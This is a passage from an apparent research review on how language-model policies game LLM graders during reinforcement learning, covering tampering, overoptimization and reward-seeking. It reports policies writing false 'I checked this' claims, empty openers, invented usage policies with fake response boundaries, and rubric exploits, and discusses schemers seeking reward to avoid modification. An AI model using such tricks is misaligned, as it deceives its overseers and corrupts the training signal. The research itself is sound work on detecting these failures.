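| Adversarial | An agent with different goals from the designers' exploits the measure | The policy writes the sentence because it expects the grader to believe it |

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of quality. With equal variances that is half a point, so quality still rises. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, which this effect can't explain, and they attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. The distribution of the noise also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very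 large differences in quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores. When a grader's scores run from 0 to 1, its errors are bounded, and the nearest equivalent to a very large error is full marks for a worthless response.

The original "I checked this" example is a case of causal Goodhart. Adding the sentence to a response that lacked it raises the score by 0.3 without changing the answer. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal Goodhart as the case where acting on the proxy may fail to affect the goal. The example fits this description whether the sentence used to come from a real check or from the question being easy, whereas "tampering" fit only if it came from a real check.

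Best-of-*n* sampling shows a difference between them, though. Suppose the sentence reflects real checking, and that on every question half of the untrained policy's responses contain it, with the same 90% and 60% accuracy as before. If we draw eight responses and keep the one with the highest score, it almost always contains the sentence. The mean score and the accuracy are both 0.90, because the sentence still reflects real checking. GRPO reaches the same score with an accuracy of 0.75. Drawing more responses from the untrained policy would never produce that gap. Training produced it by changing how the policy comes to write the sentence, which is a point in favour of calling it tampering.

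Defenders of the fixed-grader view can reply that the grader always gave 0.9 to a wrong answer containing the sentence, and that this score was always too high. Such answers made up 5% of responses before training and 25% after. The grader makes the same errors as before, but the policy now produces more of the responses that it misgrades. Both descriptions are correct.

If the sentence had only been a sign that the question was easy, choosing among eight answers to the same question by score would favour answers containing the sentence without favouring correct ones, so the score would rise but accuracy would not. Searching a fixed set of texts with a fixed function is enough to produce this gap without any tampering.

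### The run that collapsed into openers

The best example for the fixed-grader view is a training run in which Zhao and colleagues saw the policy's responses collapse into short openers. Their grader, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them. The KL divergence from the initial policy rose sharply as the responses shrank. A policy that reasons step by step usually writes such an opener anyway, so presumably it only had to learn to stop there.

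Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of graders with ten fixed strings. Four contained no words, and six were openers of the kind the policy had produced, three of them in languages other than English. They submitted each string as the response to every question in five test sets of 933 to 6,000 questions each. None of the strings contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives false-positive rates in percent, averaged over the ten strings except in the last column.

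| Grader | General questions | Grade-school maths | Competition maths | All five sets | Worst string on any set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 83.4 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 87.6 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 21.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 12.8 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.7 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 9.4 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
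| GPT-o1 | 0.9 | 17.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best graders of late 2026. The more useful finding is that errors depend on the grader, the type of question and the string. On the competition problems, GPT-4o did best and Claude 4 Sonnet did worst. General-Verifier, a model fine-tuned for checking answers, accepted one opener on 87.0% of those problems but accepted each of six of the other strings on at most 0.1%. A low average error rate doesn't protect a grader in training, because the policy needs only one string that works.

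Using a larger model as the grader did not reliably help either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models combined fairly low false-positive rates with good judgement, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model, at half a billion parameters, had the lowest rate but barely agreed with human graders on ordinary answers.

Accuracy on ordinary responses did not reveal this weakness either. On real responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders nearly as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 against 0.90, but its average false-positive rate on the ten strings was more than four times GPT-4o's. This fits the extremal kind of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy that is reliable on typical outputs fails outside their range. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* similarly remarks that a reward model's accuracy alone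 is a poor predictor of the results of reinforcement learning. Training moves the policy towards responses that the test set doesn't contain, so the test set doesn't measure the grader's errors on them.

A change to the grading prompt shows where the fault lies. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on grade-school mathematics dropped from 87.6% to zero. The strings were the same and so were the weights. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions the rate dropped only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the cause is not simply the question's presence. But both results concern how a certain model reads a certain prompt, and no policy took part in either. (Zhao and colleagues also retrained reward models to reject such strings.)

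### Why an empty opener is not a false picture

Unlike a false claim of checking, an empty opener gives the grader no false information. The text shows that there is no solution, so the grader has everything it needs to give a reward of zero. In the grid, the equivalent is that the camera sends a clear picture of an empty goal area and the counter still reports diamonds.

Someone who favours the tampering view could object that the relation between facts and text has still changed. Before the collapse, the policy's text depended on whether it had solved the problem. Afterwards it wrote an opener whatever the problem was, like a camera stuck on one image. But a stuck camera hides the diamonds that are there, whereas this policy had stopped solving problems, at least on the page, so its text hid no work. If it had privately worked out an answer before writing the opener, the text would have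 hidden a fact, but one that should have raised the score.

The same reasoning covers much else that policies learn to do. When a policy writes a fluent solution with a wrong final sum, or a legal essay that never says yes or no, the error is visible in the text, so "the grader scores this text too high" is a complete explanation. That explanation is less complete when a policy reports that it checked something, because a grader that learned to give unsupported reports no credit would also give no credit to the honest ones.

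### Whether a case can be both

The same behavior can be both input tampering and overoptimization. Everitt and colleagues call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", in which a tampered input fools the reward function, and gaming a misspecified reward function is close to what others mean by overoptimization. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that reward tampering "excludes so-called 'gaming' of a reward function". The two passages are consistent only if the second uses "gaming" more narrowly, to mean exploiting a function's mistakes without interfering with the reward process. Tampering and gaming are alternatives only in that narrower sense.

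Overoptimization describes what happens to two scores during training, while tampering describes how the higher score came about, so some of the disagreement is only apparent. The 0.15 in the "I checked this" example can be both, but the collapse into openers is only overoptimization. A policy that copied false claims of checking from another model's answers before any reinforcement learning would show tampering without overoptimization, because it had not yet been trained to raise its score.

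Gao and colleagues mention a case that is both overoptimization and input tampering, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. They count this as a further source of overoptimization that their experiments do not capture, because they measure how far the proxy departs from the gold labels, and gold labels can depart from what people want. It is also input tampering, because the hand presented a false picture to the camera. If the claim "I checked this" sways human labellers as readily as it sways the grader, gold scores based on their judgements will rise with the proxy, and comparing the two will show no gap.

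Even granting the overlap, the fixed-grader view implies that a developer can use the grader's errors and the amount of optimization to forecast the damage, whatever the behaviour is called. However, Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws might break down once policies could carry out adversarial strategies. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart to affect their own results, because their models were not powerful enough for such strategies. Their policies were GPT-3 models of up to 6 billion parameters, and those in Wang's experiments were smaller. Their curves describe policies that find a grader's errors by sampling, and a policy that could work out in advance what its grader will accept might find the same errors much sooner.

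## The case that the difference lies in what the policy is trying to do

Two policies can write "I checked this" in every response for different reasons. In the first, training has reinforced the sentence until it appears whatever the question. The second represents a grader, predicts that the grader will give more credit to answers containing the sentence, and writes it for that reason. Their responses and scores are identical. But on a third view of grader-directed text, only the second policy is tampering, because tampering is intentional, and the first is just a product of overoptimization.

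We make the same distinction with people. One safety inspector may tick "valve tested" on every form out of routine, while another does it to deceive head office, which reads only the ticks. If head office starts asking for photographs, the deceptive inspector will stage them, while the careless one will keep ticking the box as before.

### Reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call this motive reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they define it as the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their term "grader" includes the scorer of a safety evaluation or a monitor of a deployed model. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the type of input. For example, a model might follow rules of thumb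 about what satisfies users when it chats, but reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training.

A policy can score highly without being a reward-seeker. In the racing game CoastRunners, a trained agent learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues don't count it as a reward-seeker because it had no awareness of its situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives a similar example for language models, in which a coding model always marks difficult tests to be skipped without ever reasoning about how its reward is produced. A model that does think about the grader might still not be a reward-seeker, because it could ignore what the grader rewards.

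The definition leaves open why the policy wants the grader's approval. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might want approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Either policy would write "I checked this" for a grader that rewards it. The two behave differently once the grader can no longer affect anything else the policy cares about, because a policy that wanted approval only as a means then has no reason to seek it.

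### Wanting the reward and using it

The idea draws heavily on *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Following the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith calls a system "training-gaming" if it understands the process that trains it and explicitly aims at some component of the process that produces its reward. Some training-gamers, which Carlsmith calls reward-on-the-episode seekers, want the reward itself. An episode is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to optimize. Others, which Carlsmith calls schemers, pursue reward to help themselves or other AI systems gain power later. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both types.

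When the grader is a language model, "some component" of the reward process could be the judge's verdict, the number that the software records, or the update to the policy's weights. A policy that aims at a favourable verdict has a reason to write persuasive text, while one that aims at the recorded number also has a reason to edit the file that holds it, if it can. So a policy that manipulates its judge on purpose may still have no reason to tamper with the reward code.

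### Which motives training selects

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model is a way of reasoning about which of these motives a model will end up with. It treats a motive as a pattern of thought that influences the model's actions, and so influences whether training strengthens that pattern. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later elaboration, describes patterns that should do well:

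- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or continued influence over the model's behaviour, for its own sake.
- *Schemers* want that influence as a route to long-term power.
- *Kludges* are bundles of narrower aims that happen to suit the training tasks, such as hard-coding the answers to tests or flattering the user.

If one behaviour earns the most reward, an optimal pattern of any of these kinds will produce it. In GRPO, for example, a response that contains "I checked this" gets the same advantage whatever produced the sentence. We therefore can't tell from reward alone whether training has built a habit or a reward-seeker.

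Training might favour a habit over reasoning about the grader, because the reasoning takes extra computation. Carlsmith makes a toy estimate for schemers that if a model has fewer than 10,000 serial steps for each input and needs at least ten to work out that it should aim for reward, the reasoning uses about 0.1% of its computation. Højmark and colleagues, however, argue that tracking a grader's preferences is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, so more training should make models more likely to find it. These considerations can both be right, because a habit is enough against one fixed grader with one weakness, while a policy that faces many graders with different weaknesses would gain more from working out what each one rewards.

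The selection model also leaves out how a model's own reflection changes its motives. The later post acknowledges this omission and says reflection might turn out to be the main cause of those motives.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a policy trained on reward will not necessarily come to seek reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations need not be about reward.

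Suppose a person trains a robot to put away rubbish by pressing a reward button each time it does. The robot is attending to the rubbish when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its routines for noticing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button produces the reward, but training has never reinforced a decision to go after the button, so the robot has no particular motive to press it. If the robot is rewarded for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward. The fact that training selects for reward therefore doesn't show that the robot is trying to get it.

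On this account, a policy could learn to write "I checked this" without any concept of a grader, because it had a slight tendency to sound careful and responses that sounded careful scored well.

Turner's "reward optimizer" also differs from a reward-seeker. It is an agent that reliably chooses reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward, and it need not represent reward at all. Zhao and colleagues' policy, which collapsed into short openers, collected reward without solving anything, but presumably it meets neither definition. It had learned only to produce those openers, and if its grader had started rejecting them, it would have earned no reward and still solved nothing until further training changed it.

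Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from its rewards without learning a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the pseudonymous writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. This disagreement matters less here because GRPO derives from PPO, one of the methods Turner names.

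The greater difficulty is that a language model, unlike the robot, has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and training before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since conceded that the original argument missed this, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about reward. Suppose a policy's written reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the grader will look for a check. If the response then scores well and the update covers the reasoning, GRPO reinforces the remark along with the sentence it led to. So Turner's own mechanism could produce a reward-seeker, and we need experiments to find out whether it does.

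### When the grader's preferences change

Suppose the developer replaces the grader with one that deducts points for unsupported claims of checking. If the policy gets no information about the change, it will keep writing "I checked this" until training on the new scores removes the behavior, whether it writes the phrase out of habit or as a strategy.

The two policies behave differently if they learn that the grader has been replaced. The reward-seeker drops the sentence before any further update, and it may start inventing the lines of working that the new grader rewards. The policy with the habit keeps writing the sentence. The reward-seeker also drops the sentence if it is wrongly told that the grader has been replaced, and its score then falls because the old grader is still in place.

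To separate the two, a researcher has to change what the policy believes about the grader. Højmark and colleagues built an experiment that does this directly, and they measure reward-seeking as the causal effect of those beliefs on behaviour. Reading the policy's reasoning is less reliable, since a model can act on a belief that never appears there, and its reasoning often doesn't match its final action.

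A change in behaviour can still have an innocent explanation. A policy that is trying to help its users might stop making empty claims when told that the grader penalises them, because it infers that users dislike them too. The test therefore has to make the policy believe that the grader rewards the sentence but the user dislikes it. If the policy still writes the sentence, it is probably not doing so to please the user.

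### A definition without intentions

Under the causal definition of input tampering, both policies tamper, because neither policy's claim depends on whether it checked. Everitt and colleagues remark that competence often precedes comprehension. A policy that found the sentence by chance therefore counts as tampering as much as one that planned it.

Everitt and colleagues say their paper is solely about "outer alignment", which concerns the training process and what it rewards. Any aims the policy has of its own fall under "inner alignment", which concerns the learned model. So they set those aims aside without showing them to be irrelevant.

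There are good reasons to set the policy's aims aside. In the "I checked this" example, the gap between score and accuracy is 0.15 for either policy, and a false report misleads its reader just as much if nobody intended it. A researcher can also apply the causal definition without a theory of what the policy believes.

A policy can also seek reward without tampering. If the grader could see whether a check had taken place, a reward-seeking policy would have a reason to do the check and report it truthfully. The third view is therefore most plausible as an addition to the causal definition. On the combined definition, a policy tampers if its claims both no longer depend on its work and are made because of how it expects the grader to respond.

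The extra condition is worth including because it helps predict what the policy will do next. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a competent reward-seeker would exploit new ways of getting reward as they appeared, whereas a kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue strategies that had no precedent in those tasks. A developer who sees outputs falsely claiming that something was checked would want to know which kind of policy wrote them.

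However, some motives fall between habit and reward-seeking. The same post lists "apparent-success seeking" separately, and a policy could want its work to look successful to any reader without having a particular idea of a grader. It might deliberately write false verification notes but never think of forging a notice from the people who run the grading system. A yes-or-no condition about graders would group this policy with the habitual one, even though it misleads its readers on purpose.

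### Ranking exploits by their target

The four classes of exploit in the survey by Wang and colleagues also form a ranking, so we can use them without giving a yes-or-no answer. The last column of the table below applies this ranking to grader-directed text.

| Level | What the policy exploits | Examples from the survey | Closest kind of grader-directed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that accompany high scores | Padding, flattery, formatting | Praise for the response |
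| Representation | Shortcuts that the grader can't tell from real work | Fabricated reasoning, memorised patterns | False notes of verification |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the reward model, judge or verifier | Blind spots, injected instructions | Instructions addressed to the grader |
| Environment | Tests, logs, tools and observation channels | Rewriting tests so that they pass | None, since the policy acts on more than its response |

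Manipulating a judge is one level below tampering with the environment, and the three kinds of grader-directed text fall on different levels. A researcher can often tell which level an exploit belongs to from what the policy wrote or did, without first finding out why.

Motive does play some part in the survey's ranking, though. Wang and colleagues describe the evaluator level as the point where a policy stops treating its grader as a fixed constraint and begins to model it as something to attack. Yet they put blind spots on the same level, and a policy can hit a blind spot by accident. As far as anyone can tell, that is what happened with the openers. Conversely, a policy might add headings, which belong on the lowest level, because it had worked out that its grader scores them higher. The level shows which part of the grading process failed, but an exploit at any level could come from a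 habit or a plan.

### What the three views predict

The three views lead to different predictions for four kinds of experiment. The predictions in the table's last column are for a reward-seeker, because for a policy with only a habit, this view agrees with the overoptimization view. The predictions in the row on changing the judge depend on what a judge can see. A judge with different weaknesses may reject an empty opener that fooled another judge, but no judge that sees only the response can tell whether an unseen check took place.

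| Test | Reward-input tampering | Overoptimization of a fixed grader | Depends on the policy's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the answer fixed and add or remove the grader-directed text | The text raises the score, especially if it makes claims about facts the grader can't see | Any text that the grader overrates raises the score, even if it claims nothing | No prediction, because a given text gets the same score whatever the motive |
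| Change the judge | False claims about unseen facts also fool other judges that see only the response | The gain shrinks under a judge with different errors | A reward-seeker that learns of the change alters its text before any further training |
| Vary how often the policy writes a pattern before training | No prediction, because the definition doesn't depend on how the policy found the pattern | The policy learns high-scoring patterns that it already writes fairly often, and rarely finds the others | A reward-seeker can adopt a pattern it almost never wrote, if it expects the grader to reward it |
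| Vary what the policy believes about the grader, and leave the grader alone | No prediction, because the definition doesn't mention beliefs | The text stays the same | The text follows the belief, even against the user's wishes |

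## Tests that hold the answer fixed or change the judge

Grader-directed text may raise a score because it gives the grader false evidence, or because the grader scores that kind of text too high. To find out which, researchers can change the text around a fixed answer or have a different judge score the same response.

### One run in sixteen

In the blog post *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), Jinyan Su describes a case found by accident. Su was comparing mixtures of rewards for models that should decline to answer unanswerable questions, and used GRPO to train four base models with each of four mixtures, for a total of 16 runs. In one run, Su trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, only on question-answering problems from the HotpotQA dataset. GPT-4o graded each response against a reference answer. It also scored the evaluations, which included SimpleQA, a set of short factual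 questions that the policy never trained on.

For about 400 steps, GPT-4o accepted around 5% of this policy's SimpleQA answers. Over the next few hundred steps, the acceptance rate rose to about 95% on SimpleQA and from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar rise.

Su then took the policy's responses to 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training and searched each for the reference answer or its significant words. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, but the search found the reference answer in only 6.7%. Su does not explain why the judge accepted 95% on the training curve but 31.3% of this sample. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o accepted 50.7% and the search found the reference answer in 16.0%. The search is crude, because a correct response can use other words and a wrong one can mention the right answer. For one ordinary policy, it found the reference answer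 in 10.0% of responses, while GPT-4o accepted only 4.7%. But errors of that size can't account for the 25-point gap on SimpleQA.

Random noise in the grading does not explain the gap either. GPT-4o graded the same responses five more times and accepted 32.0% to 34.0% of the SimpleQA answers each time. Between 95% and 97% of responses got the same grade in all five rounds.

On HotpotQA, 59% of the policy's responses contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained a "Key context" section with invented background, compared with at most 13%. To test whether formatting alone would make the judge accept more responses, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to responses from several policies without changing the answers, then had the same judge grade them again. Su repeated the test using GPT-5 to reformat the responses. The table gives the percentage of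 responses that the judge accepted.

| Policy | Questions | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Trained on mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained on mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
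| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Reformatting raised the scores of the ordinary policies by 7 to 17 points. The exploiting policy gained 10.0 points in one comparison and lost between 1.3 and 5.3 in the other three. Su concludes that the exploiting policy's high scores came entirely from formatting, and that reformatting could add little because the policy had already learned the style the judge scored highest.

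The results support a weaker conclusion, because reformatting closed only between about a quarter and somewhat more than half of the gap between the untrained model's score and the exploiting policy's. The rest of the gap could come from what the exploiting policy's responses claimed, or from a style that suited the judge better than the reformatter's. Su reports only the judge's verdicts on the reformatted responses, so we can't tell whether reformatting also corrected some of the answers. Su could have learned more by removing the headings from the exploiting policy's responses and, separately, the "Key context" sections, to see which removal lowered the score.

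The "Key context" sections fit both explanations. A heading followed by orderly background makes a response look well researched, and a judge that gives credit for this has a blind spot. But the background was also false. If a section claimed, for example, that the person named in the answer also went by the name in the reference, a judge that failed to detect the false claim might accept the wrong answer as equivalent. It would then have relied on false evidence about a fact outside the response. The blind-spot explanation seems more likely for most of these responses, because GPT-4o had the reference answer and usually needed only to compare two short phrases.

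Su later replaced the original grading prompt, which was long and full of worked examples, with a five-line prompt for checking only whether the two answers mean the same thing. The behaviour has not come back in many further runs. This is weaker evidence for the new prompt than it appears, because if one run in 16 would have gone wrong under the old prompt, there was about a 36% chance of seeing no failures in another 16 runs. That chance drops below 5% only after 47 runs. Regrading the old responses with the new prompt would have been a more direct test.

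### When the more trusted judge accepts the same text

Su could compare the judge's verdicts with reference answers. A request such as writing an essay has no reference answer, so researchers often compare the training judge with a more trusted judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which this comparison fails.

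Liu and colleagues used a set-up similar to that of Gao and colleagues. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and about 164,000 of these scores were used to fine-tune Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. The *non-reasoning* judges learned to output a score immediately. The *reasoning* judges learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning before giving a score. They were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold standard's. Liu and colleagues then used each judge to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, starting from three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

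Training against the non-reasoning judges produced the familiar gap between proxy and gold scores. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while the gold standard scored them lower and lower. A larger judge delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy didn't prevent it either, nor did rubrics that the gold standard had written for each request.

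With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gap disappeared. Scores from the training judge and the gold standard both rose to high levels, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Anyone looking only at these two curves would have thought the training had worked.

Liu and colleagues then read the responses of the policy they had trained from Llama-3.1-8B. In the more than 100 examples they inspected, it consistently refused an ordinary request by claiming that a usage policy forbade it. It then wrote a false marker for the end of the response, quoted an invented usage policy written to fit that request, and praised the refusal as correct. The responses therefore combined self-praise, a false statement of fact and text disguised as someone else's.

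To defend against this, the grading prompt already marked where the response began and ended, and told the judge to treat any text crafted to get a high score as a sign of very poor quality. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but the gold-standard judge still accepted it. In an example they print in full, the judge repeats the invented policy as fact in its reasoning, finds nothing adversarial, and gives a score of 9.

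The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy won 89.6% of comparisons on the benchmark's creative-writing requests, and only OpenAI's o3 did better among the 28 other models in the ranking. It scored 39.1% on the harder requests, which include many software and mathematics problems. The policies trained from the other two base models did worse on the benchmark.

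Comparing the judges suggests why the gold standard accepted this text. The table's agreement figures measure how closely each judge's scores matched the gold standard's on ordinary responses, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

| Training judge | What it learned from | Agreement | Policies' final gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | Gold scores | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | Gold scores and rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
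| 8B, reasoning | Gold scores only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | Gold reasoning and scores | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | Gold reasoning and scores | 89.3 | High |

Agreement with the gold standard does not predict the outcome. The third and fourth judges agree with it almost equally well, but the policies trained against them ended up with opposite results. The last two judges both imitated the gold standard's reasoning, and Liu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning made them more effective. The results also fit a less encouraging explanation. A judge that has learned to reason like the gold standard has probably learned to make the same mistakes, so a policy that exploits the judge will also have found a way to exploit the gold standard.

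GPT-4.1 is a better test because the training judge did not learn from it. But it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so its verdicts don't show how well the text would work on judges from other developers.

Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy against a reasoning judge that compares two responses. The policy restated the user's request with invented demands that its own response met and the other response might not, and surrounded this with false boundaries and repeated self-praise. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented demands as the user's. The policy won 90.8% of comparisons on creative writing and scored 86.2% on the harder requests, so the weakness extended beyond creative writing.

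These results show a limit of comparing a proxy with a gold standard. If *q* is the true quality of a response, and each judge's score is *q* plus an error, then

proxy score − gold score = (*q* + proxy error) − (*q* + gold error) = proxy error − gold error

The gap measures only the difference between the two judges' errors. If, in the "I checked this" example, a gold judge also gave 0.9 to every response containing the sentence, then after training both mean scores would be 0.90 while accuracy would be 0.75, and the comparison would show no gap. A gap is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but the lack of one can mean either that nothing has or that both judges accept the same manipulation.

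The invented usage policy is a good candidate for false evidence. It makes a false claim about the rules that apply outside the response and, as the tampering view predicts, it misled the training judge, the gold standard and, in a different kind of test, GPT-4.1. But the judges had some means of detecting it. Neither the user's request nor the grading rules in the prompt mentioned such a policy, and it appeared inside the part of the prompt marked as the response. A judge that reliably separated instructions from data could have rejected it, so part of the failure came from the judges themselves.

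### Errors in the grader and gaps in the rubric

Judges from different developers are less likely to share a weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to study policies that learn from rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. In some runs the grader was the weak GPT-4o-mini, and in others it was gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold standard.

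The panel used the same rubrics as the training grader, so any difference between their scores came from how they applied the criteria. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They then calculated

exploitation rate = points newly credited that all three panel members reject ÷ all points newly credited

If the policy newly earned 20 points and the whole panel rejected 13 of them, the rate would be 65%. A point counts only if every panel member rejects it, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

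With the weak grader, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, the panel judged most of the policy's newly gained credit to be undeserved. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak grader on medical questions.

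Results on HealthBench, an outside test that scores medical conversations using rubrics written by physicians, were consistent with the panel's. The policy trained with the weak grader reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, a criterion asked for several things and the response supplied only some of them. In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the response left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the one required. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the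 mistakes come from the difficulty of grading by rubric and not from one model's particular weaknesses.

The strong grader had fewer weaknesses, but largely the same ones, which complicates the prediction that a different judge would not be misled by the text. The result still favours the overoptimization view for most of these cases, because the absence of some required content was visible in the grader's input. False evidence does not explain well why a grader would give credit for something the response never said.

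The panel found a different problem when it graded without the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues compared two versions of the same model, one before training and one after training on medical questions with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but the same three models preferred the untrained version on 78.4% without them. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

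The rubrics may explain the reversal. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on whether the content was true or on leaving something out. As training went on, responses grew longer and included more claims, more of them false. A grader that nobody had misled could apply such a rubric perfectly and still reward a worse response, because the error is in the criteria the designers wrote.

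Even a varied panel is an imperfect gold standard because, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, its members may share weaknesses with the training graders. The panel agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with each other, but that test covered particular criteria and did not use text optimized to mislead. The researchers also ran each configuration only once because of the cost.

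They therefore tried a measure that uses no judge, so persuasive text can't sway it directly. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sampled responses, and calculated how much less likely the policy would be to produce the same responses without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, even though the training score continued to rise. But the evidence that the measure works is its correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, so nobody has yet shown that it would catch something the panel missed.

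### Crossing right and wrong answers with the text

None of these studies isolates the effect of grader-directed text. Su's reformatters rewrote whole responses, Liu and colleagues' policies replaced the answer with a refusal, and Mahmoud and colleagues' policies changed the length and content of their responses at the same time. A cleaner experiment would start with answers already labelled right or wrong by a reference. Researchers would run the judge on each answer with and without the text, and record how often it accepts right and wrong answers in each case.

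The wrong answers show how much the text raises the judge's false-positive rate, but the right answers are needed to interpret that rise. If acceptance rises equally for both, the text has made the judge more lenient. If it rises only for wrong answers, the text has made the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the text really is a sign of quality, it should raise acceptance more for right answers than for wrong ones.

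Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges that can read images. Each judge saw a medical image, chart or photograph, a question about it, and a proposed answer, but no reference answer. Of the proposed answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied the accompanying explanation. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations, which were plain justifications, step-by-step reasoning, or arguments based on one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table shows the average percentage of answers the judges accepted.

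| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 76.7 |
| Plain justification | 70.3 | 87.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4 | 88.3 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 70.1 | 87.4 |

Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to separate leniency from the ability to discriminate:

- discrimination: *d*′ = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(share of right answers rejected)
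- strictness: *c* = ½[*z*(share of wrong answers rejected) + *z*(share of right answers rejected)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Based on the averages in the table, a plain justification lowers *c* from −0.46 to −0.84 but raises *d*′ only from 0.54 to 0.61. Calculating *c* and *d*′ for each judge and then averaging gives much the same result, in which strictness (*c*) clearly falls and discrimination (*d*′) shows no clear change.

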